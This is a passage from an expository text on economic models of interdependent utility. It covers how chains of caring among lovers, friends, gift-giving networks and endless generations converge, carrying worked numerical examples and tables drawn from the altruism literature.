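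Simon and colleagues describe another kind of even-handed group, in which members care about how the group as a whole is doing rather than directly about one another, and the group does better when its members are happy. Their example is a group of volunteers choosing their next activity. Treating the group as one more agent leaves only two weights per member. One is how much the member cares about the group's success, and the other is how much the member's total utility adds to that success. Multiplying the two gives the strength of the feedback through that member, and the feedback dies out if these products sum to less than one. Suppose the weights are ½ and 0.3 for every volunteer, so each product is 0.15. Five volunteers give a sum of 0.75 and six give 0.9, but a seventh would raise it to 1.05, so adding members can stop the feedback from dying out even if no member's feelings change.

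### Caring about a stranger

The routes in a group need not form loops. If Ann cares about Ben and Ben cares about Cleo, each with a weight of ½, and these are the only feelings in the group, Ann has a reduced-form weight of ¼ on Cleo, whom she doesn't know, much as Cleo acquired one on Ben at the dinner. Simon and colleagues call this a provocative feature of altruistic models, one that two-person models cannot have.

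A chain like this has no upper limit on its weights. If both weights are 3, Ann's weight on Ben is 3 and her weight on Cleo is 9, and the series stops there because no route is longer than two steps. The spectral radius is zero. Only feelings that travel in a circle can grow without end, which also explains how people whose weights sum to far more than one can pass the dominant-diagonal test. With private payoffs of 1, the three totals are 13, 4 and 1. If each person's utility is measured in units of that person's total, Ann's weight on Ben becomes 3 × 4/13, or 0.92, and Ben's on Cleo becomes 3/4, both below one.

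These large weights have two odd consequences. One more unit for Cleo raises Ann's total utility by 9 but Cleo's own by only 1, and Ann would give up nearly nine units of her private payoff for Cleo to get it. A separate condition on the direct weights rules out each consequence.

If the care that each agent *gives* sums to less than one, nobody's private payoff matters more to another agent than to its owner. Suppose Ben's private payoff rises by one unit. Ann receives none of it directly, so her gain is the sum of the other people's gains, each multiplied by her weight on that person. Because her weights sum to less than one, her gain must be smaller than the largest gain in the group. The same is true of everyone except Ben, so Ben gains the most.

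If the care that each agent *receives* sums to less than one, nobody weighs another's private payoff above their own. Let Ben be any agent other than Ann. Every route from Ann to Ben ends with a step from somebody who cares about him. Her reduced-form weight on Ben is therefore found by multiplying her reduced-form weight on each of those people (possibly including herself) by that person's direct weight on Ben, then adding the results. Because the direct weights sum to less than one, the total is smaller than Ann's largest reduced-form weight. This holds for every agent other than Ann, so her largest weight must be on herself.

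People who each give less than one in total may still put someone else first. Suppose Ben and Cleo love each other with a weight of 0.9, and Ann loves Ben with a weight of 0.9 while nobody loves Ann. Each of the three gives 0.9. Ben and Cleo's love for each other magnifies the effect of either one's payoff on both their utilities, and Ann's utility includes 0.9 of Ben's. Her reduced-form weight on Ben's private payoff is therefore 4.74, against 1 on her own, so she would give up nearly five units of her own payoff for one unit of his. Ben's payoff still matters more to Ben, at 5.26, as the condition on giving requires. The condition on receiving fails, because Ben receives a total of 1.8.

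If instead Ben loves Ann and she loves nobody, the weights each person receives sum to 0.9, and the weights Ben gives sum to 1.8. One unit for Ann now adds 1 to her total and 4.74 to Ben's. One unit for Ben adds 5.26 to his own total, so he still weighs his own payoff more heavily than hers.

Both conditions compare weights on the common scale, so changing one person's units can make either hold or fail. A weaker statement holds in any units. In any group whose series converges, Ann's reduced-form weight on Ben relative to herself, multiplied by Ben's on Ann relative to himself, is below one. This product is the total weight of all the trips from Ann to Ben and back. Ann can repeat the trip any number of times, so her weight on herself contains a geometric series in the product, which converges only if the product is below one. Ann may therefore put Ben far ahead of herself, but then Ben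 can't also put her ahead of himself. If a couple each try to give the other the larger share of the dinner, their preferences can't come from a convergent regress, however many friends they have.

### Where a chain of caring stops

Suppose that each agent's weights, including the weight on its own private payoff, sum to one, as in Simon and colleagues' version of the couple. Ann's equation is then U₁ = p₁v₁ + a₁₂U₂ + a₁₃U₃, with p₁ + a₁₂ + a₁₃ = 1. Weights that sum to one can serve as probabilities. A chain that starts at Ann stops there with probability p₁, moves to Ben with probability a₁₂, and moves to Cleo with probability a₁₃. At each later step, the weights of the person it has reached give the probabilities of stopping or moving on in the same way.

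Ann's reduced-form weight on Cleo's private payoff is the probability that a chain starting at Ann stops at Cleo. The two are equal because a chain from Ann either stops at once or continues as if it had started at the next person, so the stopping probabilities satisfy the same equations as the utilities. Ann's total utility is therefore the average private payoff of the person at whom the chain stops. The chain is certain to stop if everyone can reach, directly or through others, someone who puts some weight on their own payoff.

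For the three friends with weights of 0.4 on one another, this leaves 0.2 for each person's own payoff. A chain that starts at Ann stops at Ann with probability 3/7 and at each of the others with probability 2/7. The ratio is two thirds, as before. (If some people give more than others, making the weights sum to one can change preferences, as it did for the couple.)

The group approaches impartiality at the bound because the chains get longer. With a weight of 0.2 on each person's own payoff, a chain moves four times on average before it stops, and with 0.02 it moves 49 times. When chains are that long, Ann's and Ben's are about equally likely to stop at any given person, so their rankings of outcomes nearly coincide.

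Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson (2019), in *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks*, use such weights to pick one option for a whole group, for example a restaurant for a family. The best option maximises the sum of total utilities. Since every total is a mixture of private payoffs, this is the same as maximising a weighted sum of private payoffs, in which each person's weight is the sum of everyone's reduced-form weights on that person. They compare their approach to PageRank, which ranks web pages by imagining a reader who follows links at random. They also note that their equations are a special case of Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model of how opinions spread.

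It matters a good deal whether people care about each other's private payoffs or each other's total utilities. In a four-person example, Salehi-Abari and colleagues calculate the weights both ways:

| Person | Weight if people care about private payoffs | Weight if people care about total utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 2.36 |

Person 3 has the largest weight in the first column but less than half that weight in the second. The others care about her a great deal, but she puts only 0.2 on her own payoff and 0.6 on person 4's utility, so most chains that reach her move on to person 4. They usually stop there, because he puts 0.8 on his own payoff. The best way to please person 3 is therefore to please person 4. In their simulations on random networks, choosing for the group as if nobody cared about anyone else often led to a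 worse option, sometimes a considerably worse one.

### Gifts between friends

Reduced-form weights also determine who gives money to whom. *Altruism in Networks* (Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet, 2016) models people with different incomes who may give to those they care about, each deciding in light of what the others give. People in the model can care about others' private payoffs and total utilities. Following Bergstrom, the model requires the largest eigenvalue of the weights on total utilities to be below one. Dividing each person's reduced-form weights by their weight on themselves then gives ratios like the two thirds above. The model also assumes that every ratio is below one, so that people value their own private payoff above anyone else's. This is a further assumption, because Ann's ratio in the example of her unrequited love for Ben is 4.74 even though the group's regress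 converges.

A person gives to a friend until the value of one more euro to the giver equals its value to the friend multiplied by the ratio. In the paper's worked examples, the giver stops when the friend is still poorer by a fixed amount, which is smaller for closer friends. Money flows along the path with the largest product of ratios, even if that path goes through other people. If Ann is rich, Cleo is poor and Ann hardly cares about Cleo, Ann may give to an intermediary, Ben, who gives to Cleo.

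We can't tell from Romeo's choices whether he cares about Juliet's private payoff or her total utility, and so whether the regress exists. In a network, intermediaries sometimes let us tell. If people care only about each other's total utilities, Ann's ratio on Cleo is at least as large as her ratio on Ben times his on Cleo, because her weight on Cleo includes the routes through Ben. A direct gift from Ann to Cleo is then always at least as good as one that passes through Ben, and Bourlès and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium without intermediaries. So if researchers find intermediaries in data on real gifts, and the pattern of gifts is the only equilibrium, people do not care about total utilities alone. Finding no intermediaries doesn't show that they do, since some networks without intermediaries can't come from such caring either. The test also assumes the rest of the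 model, including that there are no transaction costs. With such costs, Ann might give through Ben only because it is convenient.

Because gifts respond to income, redistribution can hurt the poorest person. Suppose three people stand in a line, each is friends only with their neighbours, and friends tolerate a gap of 2 in consumption. Their incomes are 3, 8 and 0. The middle person gives 3 to the poorest, and they consume 3, 5 and 3. Now a government takes 3 from the middle person and gives 2 to the first person and 1 to the poorest. Incomes are more equal, at 5, 5 and 1, but the middle person now gives only 1, and they consume 5, 4 and 2. The poorest person's consumption has fallen by a third because most of the money taken from her friend went to someone who isn't her friend and gives her nothing.

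Caring about total utilities would not have saved the third person. The first would have cared about her somewhat through the middle person, but because the ratios multiply along the line, he would have tolerated a gap of up to 4 between them, and the gap is only 3.

More affection can have similar results. In another example, two separate lines of three people consume 19, 16 and 13 in the first line and 20, 17 and 14 in the second. The richest person in the first line then befriends the poorest in the second and starts sending that person money. This lowers consumption to 18, 15 and 12 for the giver's line and raises it to 21, 18 and 15 for the receiver's, so inequality increases.

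In earlier theory, small redistributions have no effect if gifts link everyone, because people adjust their gifts to undo the change. Bourlès and colleagues find that gifts rarely link everyone. They simulated 20 people who all cared about one another, with ratios drawn at random between 0.25 and 0.75 and incomes drawn at random between 0 and 1,000. Gifts linked everyone in only 0.6% of 1,000 runs.

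In a follow-up, *Altruism and Risk Sharing in Networks*, Perez-Richet, Bramoulle and Bourles study how well such gifts protect people from bad luck. They find that the gifts insure people efficiently against any loss of income if links of perfect altruism, meaning ratios of one, lead from everyone to everyone else. Caring about total utilities can't produce such a network if the regress converges. One person's ratio on another is at least the product of the ratios along any path between them, so any two people in the network would have ratios of at least one on each other. Convergence requires the product of those two ratios to be below one. A family whose members care about each other's total utilities can come close to full insurance, but the closer it comes, the larger those utilities grow.

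## Two people whose feelings are not proportional

So far, one more unit of happiness for Juliet has always added the same amount to Romeo's, however happy she already was. Sympathy need not work that way. Romeo might care a great deal whether Juliet is miserable or content, and hardly notice whether she is content or delighted. His equation then has a curve f in place of a weight:

U₁ = v₁ + f(U₂)

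The slope of f, the rate at which Romeo's total utility rises with Juliet's, now replaces the direct weight. This slope depends on how happy Juliet already is, so the same couple can have mild feelings at one level of happiness and runaway feelings at another.

### None, one or several solutions

When feelings are proportional, the two equations are straight lines, which cross once, never or everywhere. The lines for Pearce's lovers, each of whom has to be one unit happier than the other, never cross. When feelings are not proportional, the equations can be curves, which can also cross twice. Ray and Vohra borrow an example from *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games* (Vasquez and Weretka, 2020), in which each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both equations hold when both utilities are 0 and when both are 1, so the two people could both be unhappy or both be happy.

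The unhappy solution is fragile, though. The slope of the square root is ½ at 1 but grows without limit near 0. If both people are at 0.01, the next rounds give 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75, on the way to 1. Changing the dinner's private payoff also changes the solutions, even if the couple's feelings stay the same. Any positive payoff for both removes the unhappy solution. If the dinner is worth 0.1 to each, the only solution is about 1.19. If it is worth −0.2 to each, there are again two solutions, 0.52 and 0.08. Below −¼ there are none, because the rounds carry the totals below zero, where the square root doesn't exist.

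Misery is more stable if sympathy is S-shaped. Suppose that each person gains 2.5u²/(1 + u²) from the other's total utility u when u is positive, and nothing otherwise. Romeo then never gains more than 2.5 from Juliet's happiness, however happy she is, and this bound guarantees a solution. If neither gets anything from the dinner itself and both start at 2.5, each round of updating can only lower their totals, but never below zero, so the totals must converge to a solution. More generally, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution for any continuous, bounded feelings, including hostile ones.

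But this couple has three solutions, with both people at 0, at ½ or at 2. If both start at 0.6, they go to 0.66, 0.76, 0.92 and on up to 2. If both start at 0.4, they go to 0.34, 0.27, 0.16 and on down to 0. Small errors shrink near 0 and 2 because the slopes there are 0 and 0.4, but they grow near ½ because the slope there is 1.6.

### Catching a mood

Most of the authors discussed so far would exclude such a couple, but Vasquez and Weretka include them. Vasquez and Weretka study games whose players have affective empathy, a term from psychology for the automatic spread of emotions from one person to another. Ray and Vohra contrast it with cognitive empathy, which works through other people's intentions and beliefs. Affective empathy produces emotional contagion, and on this view, when there are several solutions, each is a different mood that the same people can share in the same circumstances.

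The couple with S-shaped responses shows how this could work. Suppose Romeo arrives at 2 and Juliet at 0, and neither gets anything from the dinner itself. They both end up at 2 if Juliet reacts first and at 0 if Romeo does. A shared mood can also outlast its cause. If a dinner is worth 0.12 to each of them, the only solution is about 2.19, so even a miserable couple cheers up. When the dinner ends and their private payoffs return to zero, they come down to 2 and stay there.

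Vasquez and Weretka prove that their games always have an equilibrium and, outside exceptional cases, only finitely many. One exception is the linear couple with weights of exactly one and a dinner worth 2 to Romeo and −2 to Juliet. Their equations have infinitely many solutions, but the slightest change in either weight leaves a single solution.

If we keep several solutions, a dinner no longer determines how well off anyone is. Romeo's preference between two restaurants may then depend on which mood he expects at each. That seems acceptable if utility means how a person feels, but less so if utility is supposed to rank outcomes, as it is in most of the models here.

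### Conditions on the slopes

Ray and Vohra's coherence excludes this ambiguity by requiring exactly one solution. Their boundedness test alone would not exclude it, because the square-root couple passes the test (any number above 1 has a smaller square root) but has two solutions. Pearce's lovers with weights of 2 fail the test, although they have only one solution.

Ray and Vohra also require what they call subcoherence, meaning that every part of the group is coherent when the other people's utilities are held fixed. Coherence of the whole group does not guarantee this. In their example, three people together always have exactly one solution, but when the first person's utility is fixed at 0.95, the other two have three solutions for one choice of actions.

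Coherence is hard to check directly, so economists look for conditions on the slopes that guarantee all or part of it. Replacing the direct weights in A with the slopes gives a matrix J, called the Jacobian. For a group with fixed, non-negative weights, several tests agree. With curves or negative feelings they can give different results, and the strongest test is *contraction*. A round of reassessment is a contraction if it reduces the distance between any two lists of utilities to at most a fixed fraction of what it was, such as 0.9. The distance between two lists is the largest gap for any one agent. There can't be two solutions, because a round would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. The rounds also reach the solution from any starting point, since each change is at most 0.9 times the one before.

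A dominant diagonal is a weaker condition. When the functions are curved, it has to hold at every level of utility, but the sums of the slopes may approach one as people get happier.

A still weaker condition is that every subgroup has a spectral radius below one, which lets love and resentment offset each other. Take the three friends with weights of 0.6, whose totals grew without limit, and suppose that Cleo comes to resent Ben with a weight of −0.6. The spectral radius drops from 1.2 to 0.6, and if dinner is worth 1 to each, the totals settle at 4 for Ann, 4 for Ben and 1 for Cleo. The group still fails the dominant-diagonal test, because that test ignores whether a weight is positive or negative.

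The words "every subgroup" matter once some feelings are negative. Suppose Ann loves Ben and Cleo with a weight of 2 each, Ben loves Ann with a weight of 2, and Cleo resents Ann with a weight of −2. When Ann cheers up, Ben's pleasure and Cleo's displeasure cancel out in Ann's next total, and the rounds soon stop. The spectral radius of the whole group is zero. But if Cleo's mood could not change, Ann's and Ben's reactions to each other would grow without limit.

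The weakest of the four conditions is that I − J is a P-matrix at every level of utility. Heifetz and colleagues show that either a dominant diagonal or a spectral radius below one for every subgroup is enough to guarantee this.

### Someone always holds back

Heifetz and colleagues interpret the P-matrix condition to mean that someone always fails to reinforce a shift. They base this on a result that David Gale and Hukukane Nikaido published in 1965. Suppose people's utilities change in any way, up for some and down for others, and everyone recalculates in light of the change. If the condition holds, at least one person falls short of the change supposed for them. For example, someone supposed to be one unit happier turns out to be less than one unit happier, or even unhappier than before.

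If Romeo loves Juliet with a weight of 2 and she resents him with a weight of −1, a dinner worth 3 to him and 6 to her gives them totals of 5 and 1. If we suppose instead that both are one unit happier, at 6 and 2, Romeo's recalculated total rises to 7, but Juliet's falls to 0. With Pearce's lovers, by contrast, both totals rose from −0.9 to −0.8, twice as far from their solution of −1.

This is enough to rule out two solutions for the same dinner. If there were two, we could start from one and imagine everyone at the other. Everyone would recalculate and get exactly the imagined total, because those totals satisfy the equations too. But the condition requires someone to fall short. With curves, the condition must hold at every level of utility for this argument to work, not only near the solutions. The S-shaped couple meets it near 0 and near 2, but fails it in between.

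The argument shows that there is at most one solution, but it doesn't show that one exists. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which both people are altruistic and every slope is below one. When one person's happiness is at a level u of zero or more, the other gains u + e⁻ᵘ from it, with a slope of 1 − e⁻ᵘ that approaches one as u rises. (A similar formula covers negative levels.) This gain is always greater than u, so if the dinner is worth nothing to either of them, each would have to be happier than the other, as with Pearce's lovers, which is impossible. Starting from 0, their totals rise to 1, 1.37, 1.62 and 1.82 in the first four rounds. They reach only about 6.9 after a thousand rounds, but they never stop growing. If the dinner is worth −0.01 to each of them, there is a solution, with both at 4.6. If it is worth −0.0001, both are at 9.2.

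This couple also passes the dominant-diagonal and spectral-radius tests. Only contraction fails, because no fixed factor below one bounds all the slopes. Heifetz and colleagues credit Hori with two remedies for altruistic people: requiring the Hawkins–Simon condition uniformly, which keeps the slopes from approaching the limit, or bounding the feelings.

### Love met by spite

The couple in which Juliet resents Romeo has a product of weights of −2. Their solution looks sensible:

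U₁ = (v₁ + 2v₂)/3

U₂ = (v₂ − v₁)/3

Romeo is better off when either of them eats well, and Juliet is better off when she eats well and he doesn't. Yet the swings in their totals keep growing, as before. Starting from private payoffs of 3 and 6, the totals are 45 and 9 after five rounds. Heifetz and colleagues note that this happens whenever the product is below −1, however small the initial error.

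The totals of 5 and 1 are a fair description of two people whose moods shift gradually, but a poor one of two people who react fully and at once. If Romeo and Juliet move only halfway to their new values in each round, the swings shrink by about 13% a round and the couple spirals in to 5 and 1. They also settle there with any other step of less than two thirds of the way. Slower adjustment didn't help Pearce's lovers, because their errors always grow in the same direction. Here each swing provokes a swing back, and the swings grow only because the couple overshoots.

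When two people hate each other, the product of their weights is positive, as it is for lovers, and one person's misery adds to the other's joy. Ray and Vohra give Bergstrom's example, in which Hatfield and McCoy each enjoy their own whiskey and put a weight of −2 on the other's total utility. Solving the equations gives U₁ = (2v₂ − v₁)/3, so each man is better off with less whiskey for himself and more for his enemy. The cases for two people with fixed weights are as follows.

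| Product of the weights | Solutions | If both react fully each round | If both react gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | One | Errors grow | Errors grow |
| Exactly 1 | None or infinitely many | No single resting point | No single resting point |
| Between −1 and 1 | One | Errors die out | Errors die out |
| −1 or below | One | Swings never die out | Errors die out if the steps are small enough |

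The P-matrix condition covers the bottom two rows, so it guarantees that a couple will reach the solution if they adjust slowly enough, but it doesn't guarantee this for three people. Suppose Ann resents Ben, Ben resents Cleo and Cleo resents Ann, each with a weight of −3. The condition holds, and if dinner is worth 1 to each, the only solution has all three at ¼. But after an error, their moods swing further and further from ¼, however slowly they adjust. At any moment at least one person's mood is moving back toward ¼, but not by enough to offset the others.

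In larger groups, mild hostility partly cancels itself. If everyone puts a weight of 0.04 on each of 19 others, each person's reduced-form weight on another is 14% of the weight on themselves. If everyone puts −0.04 on each of the others, that share is only −2.3%. Ann dislikes Ben's good luck, but so does Cleo, and Cleo's displeasure pleases Ann. Ray and Weretka (2024), in *Contracts with Interdependent Preferences*, find the same asymmetry in the cheapest way to pay a team whose members care about one another. In their example with 20 workers, a colleague's output affects a worker's pay 14% as strongly as the worker's own output if the weights are close to 4%, and less than 2.3% as strongly if they are around −4%. They limit the weights so that nobody becomes infinitely happy or unhappy merely because other people's utilities change.

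### What holds near one solution

Simon and colleagues start from a single outcome at which the equations have a solution and apply the implicit function theorem there, rather than look for a condition that covers every level of happiness. Curves are nearly straight close to a solution, so the slopes of the couple's curves there can replace the weights. If the product of the two slopes isn't 1, the total utilities are a function of the private payoffs near that solution.

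The word "near" matters, as Simon and colleagues show with the circle x² + y² = 1. Around the top of the circle, each x gives one nearby y. This fails at the point (1, 0), because an x slightly below 1 gives two nearby values of y and an x above 1 gives none. Even at the top, where the method works, it does not describe the bottom half of the circle.

For the S-shaped couple, the theorem applies at all three solutions and gives a different local answer at each. At the happy solution, Romeo would give up 0.4 units of his own private payoff for one more unit of Juliet's. At the miserable solution he would give up nothing, because the slope there is zero. At the middle solution the reduced-form weights are negative. As the dinner improves, the slope at the miserable solution rises, reaching one when the dinner is worth about 0.105 to each person. The theorem fails at that point, and with any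 better dinner the miserable solution no longer exists.

So the theorem assumes a solution, and excludes neither distant solutions nor unstable ones. Simon and colleagues could exclude the unstable ones by also requiring coherence, but they consider this unnecessary for helping people make decisions. An analyst would obtain the weights by asking questions such as "Would you give up two of your four hours of leisure this weekend if it raised your spouse's overall well-being from its lowest possible level to its highest?" Analysts conventionally scale the answers into non-negative weights that sum to one, and Simon and colleagues point out that this already ensures coherence when the equations are additive. They rely on similar conventions for other common forms. The general principle is that one more unit of value for one person should not add more than one unit to anyone else's.

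They try one such form on a couple choosing how spicy their dinner should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first person likes spice and has a total utility of 0.2v₁ + 0.8U₂. The second prefers mild food. If the second person's total is 0.5v₂ + 0.5U₁, the dinners that can't be improved for both lie between 0.01 and 0.06 on the scale. If it is instead v₂ multiplied by U₁, they lie between about 0.13 and 0.25. The range is higher because very mild food gives the first person almost no private payoff, and the second can no longer make up for a partner's low utility by enjoying the meal. The product of the slopes is now 0.8v₂, which varies with the food but never exceeds 0.8.

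The conventions work for such formulas because they limit the slopes, but they don't limit the slope of a curve drawn freehand from people's answers. The S-shaped couple's feelings fit on a scale with a lowest and a highest value, and their slope exceeds one only when the other person's total is between about 0.2 and 1.2. Changing the units would relabel the three solutions but not remove any. To rule out the extra solutions, an analyst would have to check how strongly each person responds at every level of the other's happiness.

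## An endless line of generations

When Ann loved Ben, Ben loved Cleo and no one else cared about anyone, total utilities stayed finite even with weights of 3, because the chain stopped at Cleo. But suppose Ben is Ann's son, Cleo is his daughter, and the family goes on forever. Every generation puts a weight of 3 on its children's total utility and none on its parents'. Ann's reduced-form weights on herself and her descendants are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. If each generation's private payoff is 1, her total utility is infinite, even though no generation's utility depends on an earlier one's.

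A smaller weight β keeps the sum finite. Numbering the generations by t gives

Uₜ = vₜ + βUₜ₊₁

and putting each generation's equation into the one before gives

Uₜ = vₜ + βvₜ₊₁ + β²vₜ₊₂ + …

Each generation's payoff gets a fixed fraction of the weight given to the previous generation's. Economists often rank policies with long-term effects by a discounted sum like this, and Millner (2016) calls this derivation perhaps the simplest justification for doing so.

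### Happiness borrowed from the future

The substitution never finishes, however, because after n steps the term βⁿUₜ₊ₙ remains, which contains the total utility of a distant generation. With β = 0.6, this term shrinks to zero as n grows if total utilities stay within fixed limits, but the equations don't require them to.

If nobody in the family gets any private payoff, one solution has everyone's total utility at 0. Another has Ann at 1, Ben at 1.67, Cleo at 2.78, and each later generation 1/0.6 times as happy as its parents. Every equation holds, since 1 is 0.6 of 1.67 and 1.67 is 0.6 of 2.78, yet nobody has anything to be happy about except their children's happiness. This can't happen in a finite family, because the last generation has no children, so its total utility equals its private payoff, which determines everyone else's total utility.

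Adding any multiple of this growing pattern to a solution gives another solution. Adding the same multiple whatever happens would not change anyone's preferences. But the multiple could also depend on what happens, for example on how well the fiftieth generation eats, and then the same private payoffs and feelings would produce different preferences.

Pearce objected to his lovers' solution of −1 because no plausible adjustment leads there. That objection doesn't rule out the growing pattern. If Ann overestimates Ben's utility by one unit, her own is off by 0.6 in the next round and her parents' by 0.36 in the round after, and the error keeps shrinking until the family is back on the same pattern.

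The usual remedy is to admit only bounded solutions, in which no generation's total utility exceeds some fixed limit in absolute value. Shinotsuka (2001) looks for such solutions in *Interdependent Utility Functions in an Intergenerational Context*. The restriction is reasonable when private payoffs are also bounded. If no payoff exceeds 1 and β is 0.6, all the rounds of caring can bring a generation's total to at most 2.5, so any higher total must include happiness from nobody's payoff.

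### Caring about parents as well

People also care about their parents. With a weight α on parents and β on children, the equation becomes

Uₜ = vₜ + αUₜ₋₁ + βUₜ₊₁

Kimball (1987), in *Making sense of two-sided altruism*, first solved this system for the weights on private payoffs. Counting routes, as in a finite group, gives the same weights. For now, the line has no first or last generation.

Let r be Ann's reduced-form weight on Ben relative to her weight on herself. As before, this is the total weight of the routes from Ann to Ben that never return to Ann. In a line, such a route can't go through Ann's parents, because it would have to pass through her again on the way to Ben. It must start with the direct step to Ben, which has weight β. It can then make any number of trips from Ben to his descendants and back. Each trip consists of a route from Ben to Cleo that doesn't return to Ben,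 with total weight r, and a final step back from Cleo to her father, with weight α. So

r = β(1 + αr + (αr)² + …) = β/(1 − αr)

This rearranges to αr² − r + β = 0, a quadratic equation with two roots. The smaller root is the right one:

r = (1 − √(1 − 4αβ))/(2α)

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, the roots are 0.697 and 4.303. Counting only the direct step gives 0.6, and allowing longer and longer trips gives 0.682, 0.695 and 0.697, so the sum approaches the smaller root.

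A route from Ann to Cleo has to pass through Ben, so Ann's relative weight on Cleo is r², on Cleo's children r³, and so on. The same argument in the other direction gives the backward factor

q = (1 − √(1 − 4αβ))/(2β)

which is 0.232 in the example. The ratio of q to r is always the ratio of α to β, here one third.

Ann's weight on herself comes from the trips that start and end with her. Those through her descendants have weight αr and those through her ancestors have weight βq. Both products equal (1 − √(1 − 4αβ))/2, or 0.139. Since Ann can repeat the trips in any order, her own weight is 1/(1 − αr − βq), which simplifies to 1/√(1 − 4αβ), or 1.387. The nearest generations get these weights:

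| Whose private payoff | Ann's reduced-form weight |
|---|---|
| Her grandparents' | 0.075 |
| Her parents' | 0.322 |
| Her own | 1.387 |
| Her children's | 0.967 |
| Her grandchildren's | 0.674 |
| Her great-grandchildren's | 0.470 |

The weights sum to 1/(1 − α − β), which is 5. If every generation has a private payoff of 1, everyone's total utility is 5, and indeed 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 5. About 64% of the total weight goes to Ann's descendants, 28% to Ann and 8% to her ancestors.

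### Whose concern for parents matters

If nobody cared about their parents, Ann's weight on her children relative to herself would be 0.6. Caring about parents raises it to 0.697. The increase comes from other people caring about their parents. Ann's own concern for her parents doesn't affect the ratio, because they care about her children only through caring about her. The ratio would still be 0.697 if Ann alone stopped caring about her parents, and it would be 0.6 if she were the only person who cared about their parents.

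The increase comes from her descendants' concern for their own parents. When Ben does well, Cleo is pleased, which pleases Ben, and Ann cares about Ben's total utility. For the same reason, a first generation with no parents discounts its descendants by a factor of 0.697 per generation, although its weight on itself is only 1.162.

The effect grows as the sum of the weights approaches one. The table keeps β at 0.6.

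| Weight on parents (α) | Forward factor | Backward factor | Weight on oneself | Sum of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.641 | 0.107 | 1.147 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.697 | 0.232 | 1.387 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.785 | 0.392 | 1.890 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 0.958 | 0.623 | 3.953 | 100 |

As α approaches 0.4, the forward factor approaches 1, so a generation comes to value its remote descendants' payoffs almost as much as its own. The backward factor approaches only 2/3, because each link in a chain of caring has a weight of 0.6 going forward and 0.4 going back, so long chains tend to lead to later generations. The limit is therefore impartiality toward descendants only, whereas it was complete impartiality in a group where everyone put the same weight on everyone else.

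The weights can also be calculated from the discount factors, with β = r/(1 + rq) and α = q/(1 + rq). Someone who observed only that Ann discounts her descendants' payoffs by a factor of 0.697 per generation couldn't tell whether β was 0.697 and nobody cared about their parents, or β was 0.6 and α was 0.2. They would also need to know the backward factor.

Constant factors also determine where generations disagree. Ann and Ben both value Cleo's payoff at 0.697 of Ben's, and Cleo's children's at 0.697 of Cleo's, so they agree about any division among Ben and his descendants. They also agree about any division among Ann and her ancestors, but they disagree about transfers between themselves. Ann would give up a unit of her private payoff only if Ben gained more than 1.43, while Ben would want her to give it up if he gained more than 0.23.

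This agreement depends on people caring directly only about their parents and children. Suppose instead that each generation puts a weight of 0.4 on its children, 0.2 on its grandchildren and none on its ancestors. The weights on private payoffs are then 1, 0.4, 0.36, 0.224 and so on, which don't fall by a constant factor. Ann values Cleo's payoff 0.9 times as much as Ben's, but Ben values Cleo's payoff only 0.4 times as much as his own.

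### Why the sum of the weights must be below one

If α + β is below one, a round of reassessment is a contraction on bounded lists of total utilities, so bounded private payoffs give exactly one bounded solution. With weights of 0.2 and 0.6, each round shrinks the largest gap between two such lists to at most 0.8 of its previous size. If no private payoff exceeds 1 in absolute value, the first round of caring changes anyone's total by at most 0.8 and the next by at most 0.64. After all the rounds, each person's total, including the private payoff, is between −5 and 5.

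There are still unbounded solutions, and there are now two growing patterns that can be added to any solution. In the first, each generation has 1.434 times its parents' utility, so utility grows without limit into the future. In the second, each generation has 4.303 times its children's utility, so utility grows without limit into the past. The only combination of the two that is bounded in both directions is zero everywhere.

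The condition for convergence is weaker in a finite line. If each generation's utility is measured in units twice as large as its parents' units, weights of 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.1 and 1.2, which sum to 1.3. In a finite family this changes only the labels, so the series still converges. It converges for a finite line of any length whenever 4αβ is below one, because we can choose units in which both weights equal √(αβ).

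In an endless family, the same relabelling matters. A payoff of 1 for every generation in the new units is a payoff that doubles each generation in the old ones. Ann's weights on later generations are multiplied by 0.697 per generation in the old units, so in the new units they are multiplied by twice that, 1.394, and keep growing. Each weight is finite, and her weight on herself is still 1.387, but the sum of her weights is infinite. If every payoff is 1, the equations do have a bounded solution with everyone at −3.33, but it makes as little sense as the −1 of Pearce's lovers.

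The condition 4αβ < 1 keeps each weight finite, and the stronger condition α + β < 1 keeps their sum finite, which bounded payoffs require. Payoffs may also grow, as long as they stay below a limiting growth rate. With weights of 0.2 and 0.6, that limit is a factor of 1.434 per generation, or about 1.2% a year if a generation lasts 30 years. The solution is then unique among total utilities that also grow more slowly than the limit.

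### Dominant diagonals without end

Families needn't have the same feelings in every generation. Bergstrom covered the general linear case by extending the theory of dominant diagonals to infinite matrices. This took some care, because an infinite matrix can have more than one inverse. Where only children matter, for example, we can turn the equation around and compute each child's total from its parents':

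Uₜ₊₁ = (Uₜ − vₜ)/β

Working forward from the distant past in this way also gives a solution for payoffs that start at some date, but in that solution people are worse off the higher their ancestors' payoffs were.

Shinotsuka gives Bergstrom's version of the dominant-diagonal condition for infinitely many generations. There must be positive numbers d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, all below some fixed limit, such that

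dₜ − (aₜ₁d₁ + aₜ₂d₂ + …)

stays above some fixed positive amount for every t. The numbers d play the role of the units in which each agent's weights had to sum to less than one. Under this condition, bounded private payoffs give exactly one bounded list of total utilities, and all the reduced-form weights are zero or positive.

Both fixed limits are needed. In the family where everyone puts a weight of 3 on their children, if each generation's d is a quarter of its parents', the weights become ¾ in the new units, which would be enough in a finite group. But the difference in the condition shrinks toward zero along the line, and Ann's total is infinite when every payoff is 1. If everyone instead puts the weight of 3 on their parents, starting from a first generation, and each d is four times the previous one, the difference no longer shrinks toward zero. But the d's grow without limit, and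 so do the total utilities, which are 1, 4, 13, 40 and so on.

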